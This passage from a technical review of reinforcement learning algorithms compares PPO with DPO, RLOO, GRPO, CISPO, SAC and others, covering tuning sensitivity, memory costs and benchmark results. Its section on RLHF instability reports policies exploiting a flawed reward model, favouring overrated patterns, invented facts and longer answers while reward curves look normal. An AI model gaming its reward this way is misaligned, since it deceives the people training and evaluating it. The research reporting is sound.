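An algorithm with one delicate hyperparameter can have the same sensitivity as an algorithm with a dozen that interact, even though the second is much harder to use. Adkins and colleagues therefore also propose measuring *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*. This is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user has to adjust for each task, starting from the best single configuration across tasks, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

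In the two-task example, 95% of the tuned score is about 0.81. Setting B alone scores 0.70, so some tuning is necessary. If A and B differ only in λ, adjusting λ for each task recovers the full 0.85, and the dimensionality is 1. If they also differ in the entropy coefficient, the user may have to adjust both.

For PPO without normalisation, the most useful single hyperparameter to tune for each task was λ. The best pair was λ and the entropy coefficient, and the best group of three added the value network's learning rate. The policy's learning rate came last, even though the plain policy gradient is so hard to use because of its step size. PPO may have reduced that problem, but the coarse steps between learning rates could also explain the result. Some versions of PPO gained little from tuning a fourth hyperparameter, while others improved with each one added.

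The search covered only four of PPO's 24 hyperparameters. The clipping range, the discount factor and the batch size stayed fixed, so the measure could not count them. Adkins and colleagues also counted the hyperparameters of other algorithms:

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|
| A3C, the predecessor of A2C | 11 |
| DQN | 16 |
| SAC | 22 |
| PPO | 24 |
| Rainbow, an extended DQN | 25 |
| DreamerV3 | 41 |

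PPO's larger total does not show that it needs more tuning than DQN, because many of its 24 settings can probably stay at their defaults. The two totals were also counted differently. PPO's includes implementation details, such as limits on rewards and observations, while DQN's comes from the table in its paper.

Adkins and colleagues measured the sensitivity of only PPO and its variants, so their experiment doesn't show whether PPO is more or less sensitive than TRPO or DQN. They list testing more algorithms as a next step.

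### PPO beside other algorithms

There is almost no controlled evidence that PPO needs less tuning than its rivals. A controlled test would search comparable hyperparameter ranges for two algorithms on the same tasks, with the same budget, and measure how much performance each loses when it uses a single setting for all of them. None of the experiments below includes TRPO, and none shows that PPO needs less tuning than DQN or SAC.

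Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested PPO, DQN and SAC with the same code library, Stable-Baselines3. They used seven tasks, from swinging up a pendulum to making Humanoid walk, and varied one hyperparameter at a time: 11 for PPO, 8 for DQN and 7 for SAC. The worst-performing value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of the 126 combinations of hyperparameter and task.

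Almost every hyperparameter could therefore ruin a result, but the ranges included extreme values that would be expected to do badly. The learning rates ran from 0.0000005 to 0.01, and PPO's clipping range ran from 0, which leaves the policy almost no room to change, to 0.9. Performance usually declined gradually as a value moved away from the best one, so a user who picks a slightly wrong value will often still get a reasonable result.

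One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, but these differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot (a double pendulum), the clipping range on Pendulum, and λ on MiniGrid (a maze-like task). A user therefore cannot know in advance which setting to tune on a new task. Eimer and colleagues reached similar conclusions for DQN and SAC and did not rank the three algorithms.

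They also measured how much automatic tuning improved PPO on three robots in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. The table compares the settings supplied with Brax, which are the same for all three robots, with settings found by two tuning programs. DEHB tries many settings briefly and continues with the promising ones, while random search tries settings at random. All the scores come from ten seeds that were not used in the tuning.

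| Robot | Supplied settings | DEHB, budget of 16 runs | DEHB, budget of 64 runs | Random search, budget of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 4,288 | 4,696 | 669 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,904 | 4,928 | 8,039 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 3,167 | 5,205 | 325 |

The supplied settings did better on HalfCheetah than settings tuned with a budget of 16 runs, and about as well on Humanoid. This is good evidence that the same PPO settings can work for several robots, and that a newcomer who copies them gains a lot. Brax's developers did not report how they tuned these settings, so we don't know how much work it took. With the larger budget, DEHB improved on them by 16% to 61%, although the scores for Ant and Humanoid varied a lot.

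Settings that score well during tuning can fail on new random seeds. The best settings found by random search scored 6,344 on Ant and 7,891 on HalfCheetah on the seeds used for tuning, but only 669 and 950 on new seeds. A PPO setting that looks good after a few runs may therefore have scored well only because of a lucky seed.

In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) collected a larger set of results for the same three algorithms. They drew 256 random settings for each algorithm and trained each setting with ten seeds per task.

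| | PPO | DQN | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Average number of hyperparameters that explain at least 5% of the variation | 2.2 | 2.54 | 1.86 |
| Average number of pairs whose interaction explains at least 5% | 1.62 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

By this count, PPO is between SAC and DQN in the number of settings that matter, but it has the most interactions between settings, which make it harder to tune one at a time. The differences are small, and the algorithms were tested on different sets of tasks. The percentages are also shares of each algorithm's own variation, so they don't show how large that variation is. In most task families, PPO's scores were widely spread, and more of the random settings did badly than well.

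These data could support a better comparison, because PPO ran on all 21 tasks, including the 13 for DQN and the 8 for SAC. PPO's sensitivity could therefore be compared with that of each other algorithm on the same tasks. Becktepe and colleagues published the data to help people test automatic tuning programs and did not rank the algorithms by how much tuning they need. The ranges they searched would still affect any such ranking.

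In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) required each algorithm to use one hyperparameter setting for all tasks. On six small tasks, they tested DQN, a variant they call DeepQ, and two simpler methods without neural networks. DeepQ looked reliable with separate settings for each task, but with a single setting it did worse than random actions on two of them, Cliff World and Lunar Lander. They also ran DDPG on 28 simulated control tasks and concluded that none of the five algorithms did well with a single setting.

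That casts doubt on DQN's reputation for needing no tuning, which rested on 49 Atari games with similar inputs and clipped rewards. Patterson and colleagues did not include PPO in the test, so the result doesn't show whether PPO would have done better.

They also showed how easily a comparison with few runs can rank algorithms in the wrong order. They ran each setting 250 times on each task to establish the true order, then simulated 10,000 papers, each with fewer runs and separate tuning for each task. With three runs per setting, the number Schulman and colleagues had used for PPO, the order was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% and 14%.

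Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) treat the need for tuning as part of an algorithm's performance, because an algorithm that works only in a narrow range of settings takes more expertise to use on a new task. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they trained about 27,000 policies on 14 tasks to compare versions of SAC, and included PPO as a reference. They drew many settings at random instead of tuning each version first, and looked at the scores across all those settings.

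However, this design favours SAC over PPO. Kleuker and colleagues drew the settings from a region around a configuration they had tuned for SAC, and they did not tune one for PPO. PPO might do badly with many of these settings but still do well throughout a region centred on good PPO settings.

Most papers that compare PPO with another algorithm do not try to measure tuning. For example, *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compares the two on controlling a two-armed space robot, using five seeds and 4 million steps for each. Both were tuned by hand, and the paper acknowledges that their search budgets were not equal. An algorithm may win such a comparison because somebody spent more time tuning it or knew it better.

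Limited computing power doesn't fully explain the lack of evidence. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) spent nearly a million GPU-hours tuning ten algorithms on 114 datasets, and found that tuning often changed which algorithm performed best. They studied methods that learn from a fixed dataset, so they left out PPO, which gathers its own data. The 4.3 million runs of seven PPO versions took about 4.5 GPU-years, or 39,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the same search for only PPO and TRPO would take a little over two weeks on 32 GPUs, if TRPO trained as fast as PPO.

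## 2023 to 2026: language model training turns to simpler alternatives

After OpenAI published InstructGPT, many other groups tried to train language models with PPO. Their main complaints were that PPO kept up to four large networks in memory and that training often failed. Over the next three years, researchers removed or replaced the value network, the reward model, the reference penalty and clipping. Their experiments help show which parts of PPO are necessary for training language models.

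### Four networks in memory

PPO training on human preferences uses the policy, a value network, a reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, which is used to penalize the policy for moving too far from it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the value network is often as large as the policy.

A network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. In a common set-up, each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimiser adds 12 bytes, for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. If all four networks have 7 billion weights, the total is 252 gigabytes:

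| Network | In training? | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 112 GB |
| Value network | Yes | 112 GB |
| Reference model | No | 14 GB |
| Reward model | No | 14 GB |

That would fill three 80-gigabyte GPUs and part of a fourth before the program stores any intermediate calculations. Removing the value network would save 44% of that memory.

### How training failed

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance investigated why PPO training was unstable. They trained chat models with 7 billion weights. With an ordinary PPO program, the training loss settled and the reward rose, as in a successful run. But neither people nor GPT-4, used as an automatic judge, found that higher rewards meant better answers. The policy had come to rely on a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which the researchers call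 pattern collapse.

Since the reward and the loss gave no warning, Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs to find better signs of trouble. In collapsed runs, the answers grew longer and the KL divergence from the starting model changed markedly. Perplexity, which is low when a model finds its own text easy to predict, fell. They then tried changes to PPO:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread | Did not prevent the problem |
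| Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme ones | Helped, but longer runs could still collapse |
| Normalising advantages and cutting off extreme ones | Similar, but the cut-off was harder to choose |
| Reference penalty at every token | Critical for long, stable runs |
| Entropy bonus | Worked only with the right settings and code |
| Training the value network before the policy | Made training more stable |
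| Starting from a model without supervised fine-tuning | Failed |

Reward scaling had been one of the most useful implementation details on simulated robots, but this did not carry over to text. The reference penalty was also hard to set from earlier work. Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect, while Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty essential.

PPO-max, a version of PPO that combined the most useful changes, trained stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On ordinary requests for help, they preferred the PPO-max model's answers 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30% of the time.

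Both PPO and the reward model contributed to the collapse. Zheng and colleagues inspected the reward model's worst errors and found that it sometimes gave high scores to answers with invented facts. Any algorithm that maximises such a score may learn to exploit it. PPO's clipping did not prevent the collapse, and a user who relied on the usual training curves would not have noticed it.

### DPO removes the reward model

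Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and his colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this machinery. It relies on a mathematical fact about the reference penalty. If a reward $r$ and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ are given, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

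$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. This means that the policy can stand in for the reward model. DPO takes the formula that a reward model uses to predict people's choices and trains the policy on it directly. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

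$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in brackets is 0.3 and the predicted probability that a person prefers $y^+$ is 57%. Further training widens the gap between the two log probabilities.

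DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, which together take up 126 GB in the example above. It also trains on a fixed set of answers, so it avoids the slow step of generating new text.

The fixed data can also cause problems. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two answers, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises it. This policy usually gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. The reference penalty rules this out for PPO, because it is infinite for an answer that the starting model never gives. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly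 zero, so the example shows what DPO's loss permits rather than what usually happens.

### The case for a plain policy gradient

At the AI company Cohere, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, kept reinforcement learning but questioned whether language models need PPO. They returned to REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992. Their version treats the whole answer as a single action and uses this gradient:

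$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The baseline $b$ is the average of past rewards, so REINFORCE needs no value network. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) generates several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others.

They also tested a version they call the vanilla policy gradient. Like PPO, it treats each token as an action and has a value network, but it sets λ to 1 and drops the probability ratio and its clipping. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset. The starting models, Pythia and Llama, have about 7 billion weights each.

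| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that the vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%. These differences are in percentage points, and the smallest in their table is 2.8, not 3.2.

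They also tested PPO's components separately. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it either slightly improved the results or made no difference. The reward was highest with λ = 1 and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). With λ = 0.95, the prediction error at the last token of a 50-token summary gets only about 8% of its full weight in the first token's advantage estimate. Since the reward model's score arrives at the last token, that estimate depends mostly on the value network, which may be wrong.

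Ahmadian and colleagues attribute these results to the strong starting model. A Humanoid policy starts with random weights and has to learn to walk, whereas a fine-tuned language model already writes sensible answers. After the first token, their Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They argue that large, noisy updates are much less likely in this setting, so PPO's protections against them bring little benefit.

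This explanation is plausible, but their training settings also limited the effect clipping could have. Each method took only two gradient steps per batch, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and clipping could affect only the second step. The experiment shows that clipping is unnecessary when the updates on each batch are so few and so small, but it is weaker evidence about training that reuses each batch many times.

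PPO may also have done worse than it could have. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. With Llama, where PPO trailed by 20 points, its dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. Such short answers suggest that something went wrong in the PPO run. Ahmadian and colleagues describe PPO as hard to tune, but they compared RLOO's robustness to noise and to the reference penalty only with that of a method that fine-tunes on the best of several answers, so their results do not show that RLOO needs less tuning than PPO.

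### PPO with more careful settings

In a separate project in 2024, Huang and colleagues showed that PPO could work without a search over learning rates. They reproduced OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia models of three sizes, using the same learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for supervised training, the reward model and PPO. They set the clipping range to the usual 0.2 and λ to 0.95. They ran each model size with four random seeds and documented more than 20 implementation details.

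Their best model with 6.9 billion weights won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries. Ahmadian and colleagues got 67.6% from PPO with the same starting model and dataset, although the two projects used different versions of GPT as the judge. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights also beat a 1.3-billion-weight model that OpenAI had released.

One learning rate worked across model sizes but not on every seed, and the smallest models were less reliable. In two runs of a model with 1 billion weights, the KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85. The reward was high, but the judge preferred the summaries from these runs to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the text ran dozens of words together without spaces.

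*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, compared the two methods by training a model with 13 billion weights on five preference datasets. The researchers tuned both methods and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. With all five datasets, PPO models scored higher than DPO models, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. They did better on coding, safety and reasoning but worse on truthfulness.

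The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Ivison and colleagues note that PPO took far more computation than DPO, but they did not measure how much. A team with a limited budget might reasonably choose DPO and spend the savings on better data.

They also reused the same hyperparameters on a different starting model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, which suggests that both sets transferred. With a larger reward model, PPO reached 65.8, but when they also changed the mixture of training prompts, it fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 the model had scored before any preference training.

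Xu and colleagues found a clearer case of sensitivity when they made three changes, one after another, to a PPO program that initially used batches of 64. The table gives the dialogue score from a reward model not used in training, and the share of introductory programming problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Version | Dialogue score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% |
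| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a gradually updated reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The basic program was nearly as good as the final one for dialogue, but it made the model much worse at programming, which improved only with the first two changes. The programming reward was 10 for code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The large scale of this reward may be one reason normalising the advantages helped so much.

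With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on both dialogue and programming tasks. GPT-4 rated PPO's dialogue answers better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%. On a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none, because the DPO-trained model had begun to write meaningless code.

### Checkable answers and GRPO

The programming experiments used tests rather than a reward model. A program can also check the final answer to many maths problems. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it became the main way to train models that reason at length before they answer. A checker takes almost no memory and is much harder to fool than a reward model. However, it usually gives a single score to an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

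*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for such problems. GRPO removes the value network, generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

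Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The table also gives the advantages that RLOO would use.

| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |

Within a group, the advantages from GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor. But GRPO is less sensitive to the size of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves its advantages unchanged, while RLOO's grow tenfold.

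GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and applies PPO's clipped objective to each token. It averages the results within each answer, then across the group of answers. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

In the earlier memory example, removing the value network cuts the total from 252 to 140 GB. Replacing the reward model with a checker then cuts it to 126 GB, and dropping the reference penalty as well cuts it to 112 GB.

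GRPO also has drawbacks. A correct answer may contain a useless or mistaken step, and GRPO reinforces that step as much as the rest. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing from the group. GRPO also tends to use many more answers per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because it can only judge an answer by comparing it with the others.

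GRPO can also be used for tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek used it to train its general-purpose model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits this training with better alignment to human preferences and higher benchmark scores.

### Replacing PPO's clipping

GRPO kept PPO's clipping, but several later methods changed it. DAPO (2025) raises the upper limit of the clipping range. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its gradient disappears, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The probabilities of unusual but useful continuations therefore grow slowly, and the policy may stop producing alternatives. A higher limit lets these probabilities rise further, and many users adopted it to keep answers varied.

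GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. This matches the reward, which also applies to the whole answer. Clipping then keeps or removes an answer's entire gradient.

CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, multiplies the ordinary policy gradient for each token by the ratio or by a cap, whichever is smaller. A token whose probability has already risen a lot therefore continues to affect training.

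Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, proposed CFPO, which replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty that Xie and colleagues had tested on simulated tasks:

$$w\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\varepsilon}(w-1)^2$$

Here $w$ is the probability ratio. For a positive advantage, this expression is highest at $w = 1 + \varepsilon$. Beyond that point its slope is negative, so the gradient moves the ratio back toward $1 + \varepsilon$, which clipping never does.

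The next table compares how strongly each method pushes up the logarithm of a token's probability when the token's advantage is 1. The values are for an ε of 0.2, an upper limit of 1.28 for DAPO and a cap above 1.5 for CISPO. GSPO is missing because its result depends on the rest of the answer.

| Ratio | PPO and GRPO | DAPO | CISPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.31 |
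| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −2.25 |

Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with GRPO on maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and varying how many times they reused each batch. GRPO became unstable at about 8 uses and had collapsed in most set-ups by 16. CFPO learned more slowly at first but stayed stable for longer, although two of the three models trained with it also broke down at 16 uses. The final maths scores were mostly similar, but CFPO did worse than GRPO on one set of school-level problems with two of the model sizes.

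This result limits the conclusion that clipping is unnecessary. The method used to limit policy updates hardly matters with one or two gradient steps per batch, but it can determine whether training fails when each batch is reused heavily. OpenAI's Dota 2 team had also found that using each sample eight times could prevent learning.

In preference training, Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with a clipped form of RLOO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using a public library's default settings without tuning either method. On a test of exact instruction-following, the model scored 59.6 before training, 47.0 after clipping and 55.6 after CFPO. With clipping, answers also grew longer during training, which raised the reward without a matching gain in quality. The researchers had too little computing power to test CFPO on larger models or on tasks such as long programming projects.

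### The case for keeping the value network

A good value network could estimate how each step of a long answer changes the chance of success, information that GRPO discards. In 2025, ByteDance researchers tried to recover this benefit with VAPO, a version of PPO. VAPO trains the value network before the policy and raises λ for longer answers, so that the reward at the end still affects how the early tokens are trained. Starting from the same Qwen model with 32 billion weights, VAPO scored about ten points higher than DAPO on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

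Earlier papers had supported both remedies. Zheng and colleagues found that training the value network first made PPO more stable, and Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest rewards with λ = 1. Some of PPO's poor results with language models may therefore come from an untrained value network and a λ chosen for robots. But VAPO changed several things at once. It also still needs memory for a second large network.

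### What developers use now

The largest public comparison of these methods comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths problems and a model with 8 billion weights. They found that the share of problems solved, $R$, followed a predictable curve as the computation $C$ grew:

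$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the share solved at the start and $R_{\max}$ is the level at which progress stops. The model has made half its eventual gain when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ determines how steeply it improves. These parameters help distinguish a method that learns quickly from one that ends up better.

GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Batch size also affected the ceiling. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation within each group, dividing them by the standard deviation across the whole batch and not dividing them at all gave similar results. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore seems less important than its use of a group average.

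One of the largest effects came from numerical precision. Developers often generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and small rounding differences give the same token different probabilities. If one program computes 0.010 and the other 0.012, the probability ratio is 1.2 before any learning. Using 32-bit precision in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A user unaware of this might have spent weeks adjusting the clipping range or the learning rate.

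Short tests could also be misleading, because some choices became unstable only after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and some methods that led early fell behind later. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, which uses the CISPO objective and has no value network. They ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its results closely followed the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. Model size mattered even more than the recipe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

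Khatri and colleagues did not test PPO with a value network, so their results do not settle VAPO's challenge to GRPO. They also describe what several developers use for checkable answers:

| Model | Developer | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | GRPO |
| Magistral | Mistral | Similar to GRPO, without a reference penalty |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | CISPO, without a reference penalty, with 32-bit precision in the last layer |

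In early 2026, Çağatan and colleagues called GRPO the standard method for this kind of training. Most published alternatives to GRPO still compare responses within a group but change how each update is limited.

Developers use a wider range of algorithms for preference training. Xu and colleagues say that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. Many open models, including Zephyr and Mixtral, were trained with DPO, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained with GRPO.

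Much less is public about the strongest closed models. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI and xAI for roughly tenfold increases in reinforcement learning computation, from o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but these figures don't indicate which algorithm either company used. The shift away from PPO is well documented only among developers that publish their methods, and some of the largest training runs may still use a value network.

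## 2023 to 2026: off-policy methods challenge PPO in robot simulation

In robotics, the main challenge to PPO came from off-policy methods, which store old data in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Fast simulators had made it practical to collect the new data PPO needs, especially for four-legged robots. Humanoids and robot hands have more joints and are often slower to simulate, so learning as much as possible from each step became more useful. By 2026 several off-policy methods trained humanoids faster than PPO, although most robot learning code still relied on PPO.

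### How Soft Actor-Critic learns

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and his colleagues introduced in 2018, has a policy network and two critics, which both estimate the action value $Q(s,a)$. Training repeats five steps:

1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program adds each transition to the replay buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch of stored transitions. For each one, the current policy picks an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$.
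3. The program computes a target and moves both critics' estimates of $Q(s,a)$ towards it: $$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big) - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big)$$
4. It changes the policy so that, on average, its own actions have a higher value of $\min(Q_1, Q_2) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
5. It adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the policy's randomness near a chosen level.

The term $-\alpha \log \pi$ is SAC's entropy bonus. Suppose Humanoid earns 6 points, the critics estimate the value of its next action as 490 and 500, and the bonus is 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $6 + 0.99 \times (490 + 2) = 493.08$. Using the lower of the two estimates counteracts the overestimation that occurred in DQN. As in DQN, SAC computes targets with slowly changing copies of the critics.

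SAC can learn from old transitions because the target for its value estimate needs only the recorded reward and next state, plus a new action from the current policy. This made it promising for real robots. A single ANYmal would have to walk for about an hour to gather one of PPO's large batches, whereas SAC can make many updates from a few minutes of walking. In 2023 Laura Smith and her colleagues used an off-policy method to teach a real legged robot to walk in 20 minutes. An engineer could also train a policy with SAC in simulation and then keep training it with SAC on the robot.

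### Why SAC failed with thousands of robots

For years, SAC did worse than PPO in simulators that run thousands of robots at once. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trace this to three causes. They work at ETH Zurich, where researchers had earlier trained ANYmal with TRPO and PPO.

The first cause is badly scaled action limits. A SAC policy usually scales its outputs to the whole range the task allows. Many tasks in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, set a range far wider than the robot needs, so SAC's first actions push the joints towards their extremes. Sabatini and colleagues instead calculate the range from the robot's joint limits. If a joint can move 1 radian backwards and 0.6 radians forwards from its default position, and the simulator multiplies each output by 0.5, the policy's outputs should run from −2 to 1.2. The team also starts the policy with little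 randomness, so the robot's first movements stay close to its default posture.

The second cause is that programs treated time limits as failures. Rudin and colleagues had corrected this for PPO by adding the value network's prediction of the missing rewards. That is harder with SAC, because it may reuse a transition from its buffer much later, when a stored prediction is out of date. To recompute the prediction, SAC needs the robot's last observation before the reset, but the standard interface provided only the observation after it, when the robot was back at its starting position.

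The third cause is that information about rewards spreads slowly. Each SAC target combines one real reward with a prediction of all later rewards, so information about a fall moves back one step at a time, over repeated updates. At 50 steps per second, a mistake made half a second before the fall is 25 steps away. Sabatini and colleagues use five real rewards in each target, so the information reaches that mistake in about five moves. The disadvantage is that some of those rewards result from an older policy's actions.

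### SAC matches PPO but takes longer

Sabatini and colleagues tested the corrected SAC on five four-legged robots and two humanoids on rough terrain, using rewards that other developers had designed for PPO. SAC matched PPO's return on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the humanoids. SAC used the same settings on every robot, except for a different entropy target on the humanoids. PPO also used separate entropy coefficients for the humanoids. The learning curves compare PPO with the full version of SAC, so they do not show how much each correction contributed.

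SAC still took longer in wall-clock time. These settings help explain why:

| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| New transitions per round | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| Gradient steps per round | 20 | 200 |
| Transitions per gradient step | 49,152 | 8,192 |
| Average uses of each transition | 5 | 8.3 |
| Units in the hidden layers | 512, 256, 128 | 1,024, 512, 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 at first, then adjusted | 0.0002 |

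SAC processed about 1.7 times as many samples per round as PPO, with larger networks and ten times as many gradient steps. It also had no equivalent of PPO's automatic learning rate adjustment. Both algorithms trained for 800 rounds, or about 157 million transitions. On the four-legged robots, SAC seems to have needed about as many transitions as PPO, which would not justify its extra computation.

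Sabatini and colleagues think this time gap will be hard to remove. They also found that SAC's results varied more between random seeds. On Unitree's G1 humanoid, a high reward did not always mean a natural gait.

Part of SAC's earlier disadvantage therefore came from environments that developers had built around PPO. Loose action limits and a missing final observation did little harm to PPO, so its users had little reason to fix them. An engineer who replaced PPO with SAC in such an environment would have concluded that SAC was unstable or hard to tune.

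### FastTD3 and FastSAC

A year earlier, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) had shown in *FastTD3* that an off-policy method could train humanoids faster than PPO. They started from TD3, a descendant of DDPG that has two critics and explores by adding random noise to its actions. They ran many simulations in parallel, used batches of 32,768 transitions and had the critics predict a range of possible returns instead of one average. They credit the main ideas to Parallel Q-Learning, a 2023 method that few people adopted because its separate parallel processes were hard to program.

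FastTD3 solved a range of difficult humanoid tasks from the HumanoidBench benchmark in under three hours on one GPU. Earlier algorithms had failed on many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours. FastTD3 also learned to walk in less time than PPO in two popular simulators, especially on rough ground with randomized physics. The researchers then ran one of its policies on a real Booster T1 humanoid with fixed arms and waist. They believe this was the first documented case of a policy trained with an off-policy method working on a full-size humanoid.

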